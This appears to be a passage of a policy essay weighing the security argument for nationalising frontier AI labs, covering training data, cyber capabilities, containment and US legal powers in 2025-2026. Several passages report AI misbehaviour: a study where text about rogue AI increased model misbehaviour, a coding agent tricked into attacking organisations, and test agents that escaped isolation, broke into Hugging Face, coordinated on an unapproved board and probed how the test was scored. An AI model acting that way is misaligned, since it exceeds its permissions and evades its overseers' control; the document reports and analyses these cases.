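These studies, though, gave models thin profiles rather than years of someone's searches and private messages. The marketing researcher Jacob Teeny told Kellogg Insight that people write to chatbots as they would to a confidant, and that demographic details may be too broad to help much. Detailed records of a person's fears and habits might be more useful for persuasion than age and political party. The small effects measured so far are reason to doubt that personal data makes AI overwhelmingly persuasive, but they are not enough to determine what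 the richest private data could do.

Records of which conversations changed people's minds may be a more worrying kind of private data. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations, a tiny number for a popular chatbot. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the 2026 experiments, does not let the researchers share most of the transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could train a more persuasive model. An ordinary chat log does not record a person's opinions before and after the conversation, but a company that sells advertising can often see what the person bought or clicked on next.

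Ownership by one company matters more here than the size of the corpus. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the suppliers of the best models could decide which positions those models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to them. A supplier with a billion regular users can also reach people that a better persuader without an audience cannot. That power comes from controlling a popular service, and the company would keep it even if it had to give away its whole corpus.

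### Text about misbehaving AI

The web contains many stories, research papers and forum arguments about AI that deceives people or seizes power. A model pretrained on such text might learn to act like the AI it describes.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI. When they added more synthetic documents about AI acting against people's intentions, the models misbehaved noticeably more often in tests. When they added more documents about well-behaved AI, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

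This is good evidence that training text can affect a model's conduct as well as its knowledge. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, which are far larger and go through much more training after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can itself cause bad behaviour by rewarding a model for reaching a goal through unwanted means, and agents like those that broke into outside systems in 2026 were trained heavily with it. The experiment also deliberately increased the share of certain documents, so its results cannot be used to estimate how much harm the ordinary mixture on the web does.

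Deleting bad examples may work less well than adding good ones. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained on text without toxic material were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with a harmful request. Chen and colleagues propose filtering out research papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, this could keep a model from learning particular methods of deception without making it more honest.

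The mix of content matters much more here than the size of the corpus. Adding large collections of old books or family email to a web crawl would, if anything, reduce the share of text about rogue AI. Every developer that crawls the web collects much the same stories, so the danger does not depend on one company having them. Only each developer's choice of what to add and remove is private, and an inspector with access to the training data could check that choice without the state owning the company.

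## The security argument for nationalisation, premise by premise

The case for ownership on security grounds starts from what AGI could do in a conflict between states, and training data hardly comes into it. Its advocates stress different parts of it. Put together in its strongest form, the argument has six premises:

1. AGI would shift military power so far that the country with the best system could dominate the others.
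2. Private labs cannot keep the weights of such a system from foreign spies.
3. They cannot reliably contain the system themselves.
4. Competition makes them cut corners on both security and containment.
5. Decisions with such consequences need public authority, which company executives do not have.
6. Only ownership would give the state the control that these dangers require.

If all six premises are true, the state should own the labs that are close to building AGI. Some of the premises can fail without much harm to the rest. Someone who thinks that labs can keep out spies but cannot contain their own models may still want the state to step in. The claim about ownership is essential, though, because the other premises support only some form of state control, which could be as light as an on-site inspector. The claims about spies, containment and competition also support a takeover only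 if the state would do better than the labs, an assumption the argument leaves unstated.

### Who has made the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if prestigious scientists came to think superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, might be close, the major intelligence agencies would probably start to monitor the people working on it. He added that a state could quickly nationalise any project that made enough progress. He was forecasting what states might do, not recommending it. *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes the passage.

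Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, put much more weight on military rivalry in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series. He expected superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage and wrote that "no startup can handle superintelligence", according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's chapter summaries (2024). He predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, though Buteau's *situational awareness is the ai acceleration thesis in one place* points out that he did not necessarily mean literal nationalisation. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked the forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones had not. The labs had not merged, and the government had not used its emergency powers to start such a project, though some of the deadlines were still ahead.

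The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to seize the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column of 30 October 2026, he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men should not control. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so he published a longer version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), in which he wrote that the owners should get nothing and called the matter a "sovereignty question". He worries more about who holds the power than about Chinese spies.

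Technology executives also talked about nationalisation in 2026, but their remarks give the argument limited support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory and that he favoured a close partnership between companies and governments, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned a summit held by the investment firm a16z that Silicon Valley would be nationalised if it took everyone's white-collar jobs and refused to help the military, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

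David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March, is an opponent. A podcast host asked him in November how likely it was that only the government would be allowed to use advanced AI, and Sacks did not think it would go that far. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reported that he expected a federal department that would have to approve every frontier model, and feared that officials would use it for censorship.

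### Military power

The best evidence that AI already affects military power comes from cyberattacks. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The group had convinced the model that the work was defensive testing, and the model carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses and stealing passwords. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that the model sometimes invented results, so people had to check its work.

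Models have become much better at such attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, and that a full attempt cost about £65. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models could make almost no progress.

In July the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published tests of Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, alongside the leading closed models. In one test, the models had to get through a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest finished in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished in one attempt out of ten. Another test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome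 browser. The best closed models were able to use about 20 of the flaws to run code of their choosing, while Kimi K3 could not do this with any of them. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models.

These results are impressive, but they fall well short of dominance over other countries. The simulated network was weakly defended, and the real attacks so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and outdated software. Aschenbrenner's "decisive" advantage would come from superintelligence, and no test of existing models can confirm or refute it. An advantage also has to last long enough for a country to use it, and the best open-weight models have recently been only months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so its abilities would remain available even if the US government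 took over every American lab.

### Spies and the state's own secrets

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, and that this would be the security establishment's greatest regret of the decade (Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024)). That period ended in June 2026. It is hard to tell whether he was right, since a successful theft might never become public.

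People inside the labs seem to share his worry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at the major labs assume China has "probably" already got in and could take what it wanted. He also said the labs avoid the security measures most likely to work because those would slow them down. This is hearsay, but security staff have little reason to exaggerate their own failure.

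The state has also failed to protect its secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed atomic secrets to Moscow from inside a military project with strict wartime secrecy. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency. The next year other attackers used one of the tools to spread WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted British hospitals. This case most closely resembles a theft of model weights, because the tools were software and the NSA could not get them back once others had copies.

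Physical equipment also goes missing. Observer's *Nvidia's Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 the Pentagon began investigating how a cockpit canopy and a weapons-bay door from an F-35 fighter reached Hong Kong, where Chinese authorities took them. A private company builds the F-35 under close government supervision, so the episode is evidence of weak security among contractors as well as in the state.

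A few famous failures can't show whether governments or companies lose secrets more often. Governments do have some advantages, since they can vet staff thoroughly and their spies may learn what a rival is planning. But they already vet employees and protect secrets at private weapons makers, and could do the same at a lab. The threat from spies is a good reason for much stricter security at the labs, but a weak reason to nationalise them, because a takeover would not immediately change the employees or the computers they use.

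### Containment and competition

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, is the best evidence that labs cannot reliably contain their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its most capable models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards and believed the test was isolated. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems.

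METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. They seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack. Meta announced in August that one of its models had also hacked another company.

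Woodward and Rogoyski object to the many news reports that the models had "gone rogue". They think the models did what OpenAI had asked, which was to find complicated routes through a computer system, and that the real failure was OpenAI's decision to reduce the safeguards in a badly isolated environment. The unapproved message board does not fit this account very well, because OpenAI had not asked its agents to organise themselves. But the objection is strong when it comes to remedies. Any organisation that runs an AI model can practise containment, and a government laboratory would have to run much the same tests to learn what its models could do. No government runs a frontier lab, so nobody knows whether a government would be more careful.

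The break-in also happened before the models' release. Woodward and Rogoyski complain that regulators focus mostly on the terms on which companies release models to the public. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered this failure, but an inspector who checked the isolation before the test might have caught it.

Competition probably made such failures more likely, though the evidence is thinner. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of building a leading model grows between two and three and a half times a year, and the labs depend on investors who expect frequent progress. Kokotajlo's account of why labs avoid strong security is consistent with this. However, Anthropic gave up some revenue for safety by releasing Mythos, its best model at the time, only to selected organisations, such as those that maintain critical software. It later released Fable 5, a version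 for the public, which the government considered unsafe. Amazon reportedly warned officials of a way around the safeguards, according to The Cairo Review.

Competition also gives labs a reason to exaggerate. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some announcements about dangerous models serve to keep investors interested. Ackerman mentions the same suspicion and complains that outsiders cannot tell whether the labs are "building an extinction machine" or committing fraud. A lab's own account of what its model can do is therefore poor evidence, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests deserve more weight.

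### Public authority

The claim that such decisions need public authority is mainly a moral one, and few people in the debate reject it outright. Higdon, in *The CEO and the Spy*, argues that leaving AI to private companies shields military and intelligence matters from democratic oversight. Ackerman's example is a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. He infers that Anthropic would permit anything below those limits. That inference is unfair, since other laws would still apply, but it is reasonable to object to a company proposing the limits on its own conduct.

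During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a developer asked Katherine Mulligan, who manages OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether OpenAI's contracts would require it to give the Defense Department any AGI it built. "No," she replied. "We control which models we deploy." People who think AGI would decide wars will find it hard to accept that answer from a private company.

But public authority can mean a law that Congress passes and courts apply, or a presidential order that nobody outside the government has time to examine. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to provide its two most advanced models to any foreigner without a licence. According to the company, it had about 90 minutes' warning and no details of the problem. The government may have been right about the danger, but such an order gives the public no more insight than a company's private decision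 would. Government ownership might make this worse, because the officials who judged a model's safety would work for the government that owned it.

### From control to ownership

The June order also shows how much a government can control a company in which it holds no shares. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide. A government can also use AI for its own purposes without owning the company that makes it. The Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for later attacks.

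A government can also own part of a company and control very little of it. The United States holds 9.9% of the chip maker Intel, but Observer notes that the stake came with no board seat and no right to information, and that the government agreed to vote with the board. The Intel stake shows that buying shares does not by itself let officials supervise a company, though full ownership would bring more power than a minority stake.

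The best defence of the claim about ownership is that a government that owned a lab could order it to act, while the June order could only prevent action. The government could move half of the lab's staff to security work and replace any managers who refused. It would not have to rely on what the company chose to reveal, as the public did when Anthropic removed useful evidence from the published version of METR's review of its internal data. There would also be no private shareholders pressing for an early release.

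These are real advantages, but a government can get most of them without nationalisation. A contract or a licence can require secure buildings, vetted staff and a minimum budget for safety, and a law can give inspectors access to everything. Ownership also doesn't give officials the skill to understand what they own. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) points out that AI's main actors, intellectual property and investment are all in the private sector. Observer argues that no office in Washington could continuously monitor every customer and shipment across the companies the government has invested in, and that oversight has to happen inside each company.

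The least supported premise is that the state should own the labs, and without it the argument supports control but not nationalisation. The incidents of 2026 happened under fairly light regulation, so they show the danger of leaving labs mostly to themselves, but not that strict control would also have failed. Even Aschenbrenner, whose military premises are the strongest, may not want literal ownership. The Cairo Review treats authority over a model's release as the real issue and predicts that the labs will stay private.

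Some writers avoid the problem by defining nationalisation broadly. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts subsidies, export controls and security vetoes as the beginning of nationalisation, and so concludes that it has already begun. On that definition almost any effective control is nationalisation, so the claim that only nationalisation works is true but uninformative. Opponents' arguments can also be too general. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), remarks that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership. That is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but not to reject one without examining the danger behind it.

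### The nuclear analogy

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the comparison with nuclear weapons. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds some value in such comparisons but thinks they are sending AI policy in the wrong direction.

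Gibbons begins with the decision to use the weapon. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise make a decision that affects millions of people. But a launch kills directly and within half an hour, while a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent to releasing a model that anyone can use and improve. She finds the analogy useful because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

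State ownership of nuclear weapons did not solve this problem in the United States, where it led to a system in which one person can decide to use them. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with this arrangement, that members of Congress have tried to limit it, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. Nationalising the AI labs could easily replace several powerful executives with one even more powerful official.

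The nuclear analogy also fails in ways that matter for control. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. AI's value rises gradually with its capability, so there may be no obvious moment at which a product becomes a weapon and the state should step in. Companies also have a commercial reason to distribute their models as widely as they can, which was never true of nuclear weapons.

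The wartime project is a poor precedent for taking over companies. The government owned the plants and the uranium, but contractors such as DuPont and Chrysler stayed private. A commentary in the South China Morning Post recalls that these contractors worked under federal direction, and contrasts this with today's government, which it considers little more than a tenant of the technology firms.

The project also began partly because American leaders mistakenly feared that Germany was rushing to build a bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler had decided against a rush in June 1942, after his advisers told him that a bomb would take three to four years. The Americans could not have known this, and their caution was sensible. But a government that nationalised its labs for fear of a rival's secret AGI project might be making the same mistake, and nationalisation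 would be hard to reverse.

### What a state could seize

Nuclear controls work as well as they do because a bomb needs rare material from large, conspicuous plants. Of the four main inputs to AI, only compute is much like that.

| Input | Can a state detect it? | Can it keep it from others? | Can it count it? | Can others copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Rarely | Only if the text is private | Yes, but the number of tokens says little about value | Yes, exactly |
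| Compute | Yes, if it is in large data centres | Largely, apart from smuggling | Yes, in chips | No, someone has to make more chips |
| Weights | Rarely | Until someone steals or publishes them | It can count the weights but not the copies | Yes, exactly |
| Skilled staff | Mostly | Poorly, since people can resign or emigrate | It can count people but not their skill | No, but they can teach others |

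Text is easy to hide because it takes up little space. At four bytes per token, all of Google's scanned books would take up about 19 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Model weights take up even less. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, and a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in a little over six hours. The government would then lose its monopoly, even if it still owned the original.

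Compute is different because thousands of chips in one place need a large building and a great deal of electricity. Two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so their governments can keep it from most others. Their control is incomplete, however. Observer reported that federal investigators are looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, refers to the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips into China. Even so, a smuggler has to move every chip physically and can't copy it on arrival. A government can restrict chips through export rules and data-centre permits without buying a lab.

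Skilled staff are the hardest input to seize, because a state can take over a company but cannot make its researchers stay, at least in a free country. During the Pentagon dispute, according to Slashdot, 100 OpenAI employees and 856 from Google signed a letter urging their companies to refuse uses such as domestic mass surveillance. Many of them might leave a lab that the military controlled. The Cairo Review describes this as a problem even for China, where the government has far more power over companies, because a nationalised lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind however much compute it had.

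### What seizing a corpus would achieve

If a government seized Google's corpus, it would get a copy of the text. Google would keep its own copy unless it had to delete it, and would keep its trained models, whose weights contain much of what a model can learn from the text. Rivals would lose nothing. The seizure would help the government only if it also had the chips and staff to train a frontier model, and the earlier calculation suggests that even four times as much text would reduce such a model's prediction error by only about 1%.

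Seizure would do little to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading either, since much of it is public. A government could also use private Gmail messages to train a model for surveillance or persuasion, which is a reason not to give it the archive. If officials only wanted to check the text for dangerous content, they could inspect it without seizing it.

None of the security argument's six premises is about text, so the argument does not depend on the claim about corporate corpora. The best-documented containment failure of 2026 happened at OpenAI, and the government's June order was aimed at Anthropic. Neither company has an archive like Google's.

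If the corpus claim were true and only one company had the text needed to build AGI, the government could control AGI by taking over that company. But the short leads and the success of Kimi K3 suggest that several companies in at least two countries could build it. The US government would then have to take over all the American labs, and it would still have no authority over Moonshot.

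## Legal powers for taking control, and their use in 2025 and 2026

Congress has never passed a law for taking over an AI company. The US government has older powers, most of which Congress designed for weapons, factories or foreign trade. Each covers only some of the decisions an owner could make, but officials can combine several of them, and soft nationalisation would probably happen this way.

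The Cairo Review predicts three stages before any outright seizure. First, the government gets information about what the labs are building. Second, it requires its permission for some releases and limits certain models to approved users. Third, it moves part of the work into secure facilities and directs some of the labs' capacity itself. The forecast is reasonable, but events in 2026 did not follow this order. In June the government blocked access to two models when it had no general rule requiring labs to report what they were building.

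The table lists the main instruments, from lightest to heaviest.

| Instrument | What triggers it | What it can compel | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | A need for information about national defence | Answers about models, tests and computing centres | Gives officials knowledge but no power to stop a model |
| Voluntary testing before release | The company's consent | Nothing | A president needs a statute to make it compulsory |
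| Procurement pressure | The government is a customer | Contract terms, or exclusion from contracts | Free speech, due process and the wording of procurement law |
| Export control | Foreign access to sensitive technology | A licence before any export | Something must count as an "export" |
| Priority order | A defence need | Acceptance of a government order ahead of other customers | Covers only what the company already supplies |
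| Secrecy order | A patent application that could harm security | Silence about the invention | Does not reach inventions that nobody tries to patent |
| Equity stake | A deal with the company | Whatever rights come with the shares | Needs consent, and money from Congress |
| Seizure | An act of Congress | Possession of the company or its assets | The owners must receive just compensation |

### Reporting duties and early access

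In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in support of national defence, to make developers report on their most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations. Developers had to describe their training plans, safety test results and measures to protect the model weights. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports but never finished it, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

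A president could revive the duty without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps renewing the temporary parts of the act. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) proposes a quarterly survey of the frontier labs under Section 705, which lets the president collect information about the country's industrial capacity. The survey would include models that the labs use only internally, which would be useful because the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing.

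They also recommend Section 708, which lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence and gives them some protection from antitrust lawsuits. Rival labs could use it to agree not to release models with certain dangerous abilities. The attorney general would first have to consult the head of the Federal Trade Commission and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work.

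Testing before release has so far been voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, evaluate their models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI later did the same. According to The Cairo Review, the department soon took down a web page announcing the last three agreements, apparently because officials still disagreed about the policy.

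Trump made early access more formal with an executive order on 2 June 2026, after the White House withdrew a first version in late May. The order created a voluntary 30-day channel for labs to give the government access to a model before release. The government keeps its tests classified and promises to protect the companies' confidential information. The order rejects any requirement for a licence or approval. It could hardly have imposed one, because a president can direct federal agencies by executive order but needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to impose duties on private companies.

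In practice, labs may find it hard to refuse. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two best models, and the company lost them for 18 days. This gives other labs a strong reason to volunteer. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another developer announced on 26 June that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

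### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy that Anthropic had written for government customers. In September, the Pentagon insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

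On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that officials had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut their commercial ties with it. Amodei said the Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its restrictions. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. The Pentagon could instead have ended the contract, which was worth up to $200 million, and bought a different model.

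The formal notices of 4 March relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. Section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Section 4713 of the procurement laws has an important difference in wording, as it refers to "any person" and includes the risk that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a product.

Judge Rita Lin, in California, heard the case under the first statute. She blocked the designation temporarily in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Anthropic won four of its five claims. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for speaking publicly about the dispute. The evidence included an internal Pentagon memo that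 cited Anthropic's contact with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. She wrote that the Pentagon had based its risk assessment on a misunderstanding of how the technology worked, and that the company could easily have corrected the mistake.

The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case under the second statute and upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from doing work the military considered authorised and necessary. He accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but held that the question under Section 4713 was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A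 Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The majority also decided that any faults in the Pentagon's procedure did not change the result.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the statute covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her reading seems closer to the purpose of a law about sabotaged equipment. The words "any person" give the majority's reading some support, and its practical worry is reasonable, since a military that depends on a model needs to know that the supplier won't change it during an operation. But on the majority's reading, almost any software company that enforces terms of use could be a supply-chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could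 now use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

Both rulings remain in force. Lin's injunction applies to the designation under the first statute, but under the second the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The appeals court's ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive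 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

The pressure did not give the Pentagon control of the model. Anthropic lost a customer and some of its business with defence contractors, but it kept both restrictions. The Pentagon also seems to have been inconsistent about the risk. By June the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency, according to The Cairo Review. Procurement pressure is less effective against a company with many other customers than against one that needs government contracts.

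### The June restriction on Claude Fable 5

The order of 12 June was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company, usually in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that such letters normally concern specific foreign parties that may be involved with weapons of mass destruction. This one applied to every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic described the weakness that prompted the order as narrow and kept its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, available.

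The government had no general rule to apply. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued one that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May. The Commerce Department instead relied on two provisions. One lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when technology might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about foreign intelligence had a factual basis in the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws, but says nobody had used these grounds before for a requirement that covered every foreigner.

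The main legal dispute is over whether using a model counts as exporting it. A person who sends Claude a question receives text but does not receive the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that giving foreigners remote access to software was not an export if they did not receive the underlying technology. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

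The best argument for the government's position is that foreign labs can distil a model they are allowed to use, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes this by comparing the model with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet under the export rules, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as releasing the source code. The comparison is persuasive for an ordinary user, but less so for a company that sends millions of questions to train a rival model.

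Commerce might have avoided the problem by using the president's emergency economic powers, which already support sanctions on some cloud services. But Congress has barred using those powers to restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers may well count as such materials. Each available law covers part of what the government wanted to do, but none clearly covers all of it.

Commerce lifted the restriction in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that neither model still needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored international access to Fable 5 the next day, with tighter safeguards.

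Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which removed most of the reason for a court to decide whether it had been legal. Such challenges are difficult anyway, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual form of judicial review. A company generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and cannot win just by showing that it acted unreasonably.

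Although the order's legality was doubtful, for 18 days it kept most of the world from using two of the best models available, and it probably persuaded other labs to consult officials earlier. It also damaged trust abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

### Priority orders and secrecy orders

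The Defense Production Act's strongest power in regular use is the priority order. The government places and pays for an order with a special rating, and the company must accept it and fill it before its other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies.

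In a crisis, such an order could make a cloud company give the military computing time ahead of everyone else, or make a lab answer the military's requests first. It is much less clear that an order could make a lab produce something new. The regulations let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold a version of Claude without its two restrictions, and that removing them would mean building a different product. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model on different terms. No court had to settle this, because the Pentagon excluded Anthropic instead of ordering it to supply anything.

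Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can issue a secrecy order forbidding an inventor to publish or discuss an invention described in a patent application if disclosure would harm national security. Orders last a year at a time, and the inventor can claim compensation. More than 5,000 are in force. They apply only to inventions in patent applications, so a frontier lab could avoid them by not applying for a patent. Labs already keep their most valuable methods secret for commercial reasons.

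The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so it normally cannot classify a lab's private research unless the lab did it under a government contract. Congress made an exception for nuclear weapons, whose design information is secret no matter who produces it. Congress could do the same for AI but has not, and there is no public record of a secrecy order against a frontier lab.

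### Shares in the labs

On 5 June 2026, a week before the Fable order, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, adding that it would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders, usually his opponent, had made a similar case days earlier. Trump's remarks were about sharing in the profits, not controlling the models.

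The precedent is the government's purchase of a stake in the chip maker Intel. In early August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. Two weeks later the company agreed to sell the government about 433 million shares at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. The government paid with money it had already promised: $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under a 2022 law to support chip making, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. It also received the right to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel ever gave up majority ownership of its factories.

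A much smaller holding than the Intel stake can bring more control if its terms are different. Japan's Nippon Steel, as a foreign buyer, needed government approval to buy U.S. Steel in June 2025. The government demanded a "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or sending production abroad. A golden share in a frontier lab could let officials veto a model's release, a power they lacked a clear legal basis for in June.

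Both deals would be hard to repeat with a frontier lab, because Intel was waiting for grants and Nippon Steel needed permission for a purchase. To buy shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, the government would need the company's consent and money from Congress. But Intel consented after an attack on its chief executive, and a lab that needs export licences, building permits or federal contracts may also find it hard to refuse. Such pressure would make a purchase more like a seizure.

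### Seizure without an act of Congress

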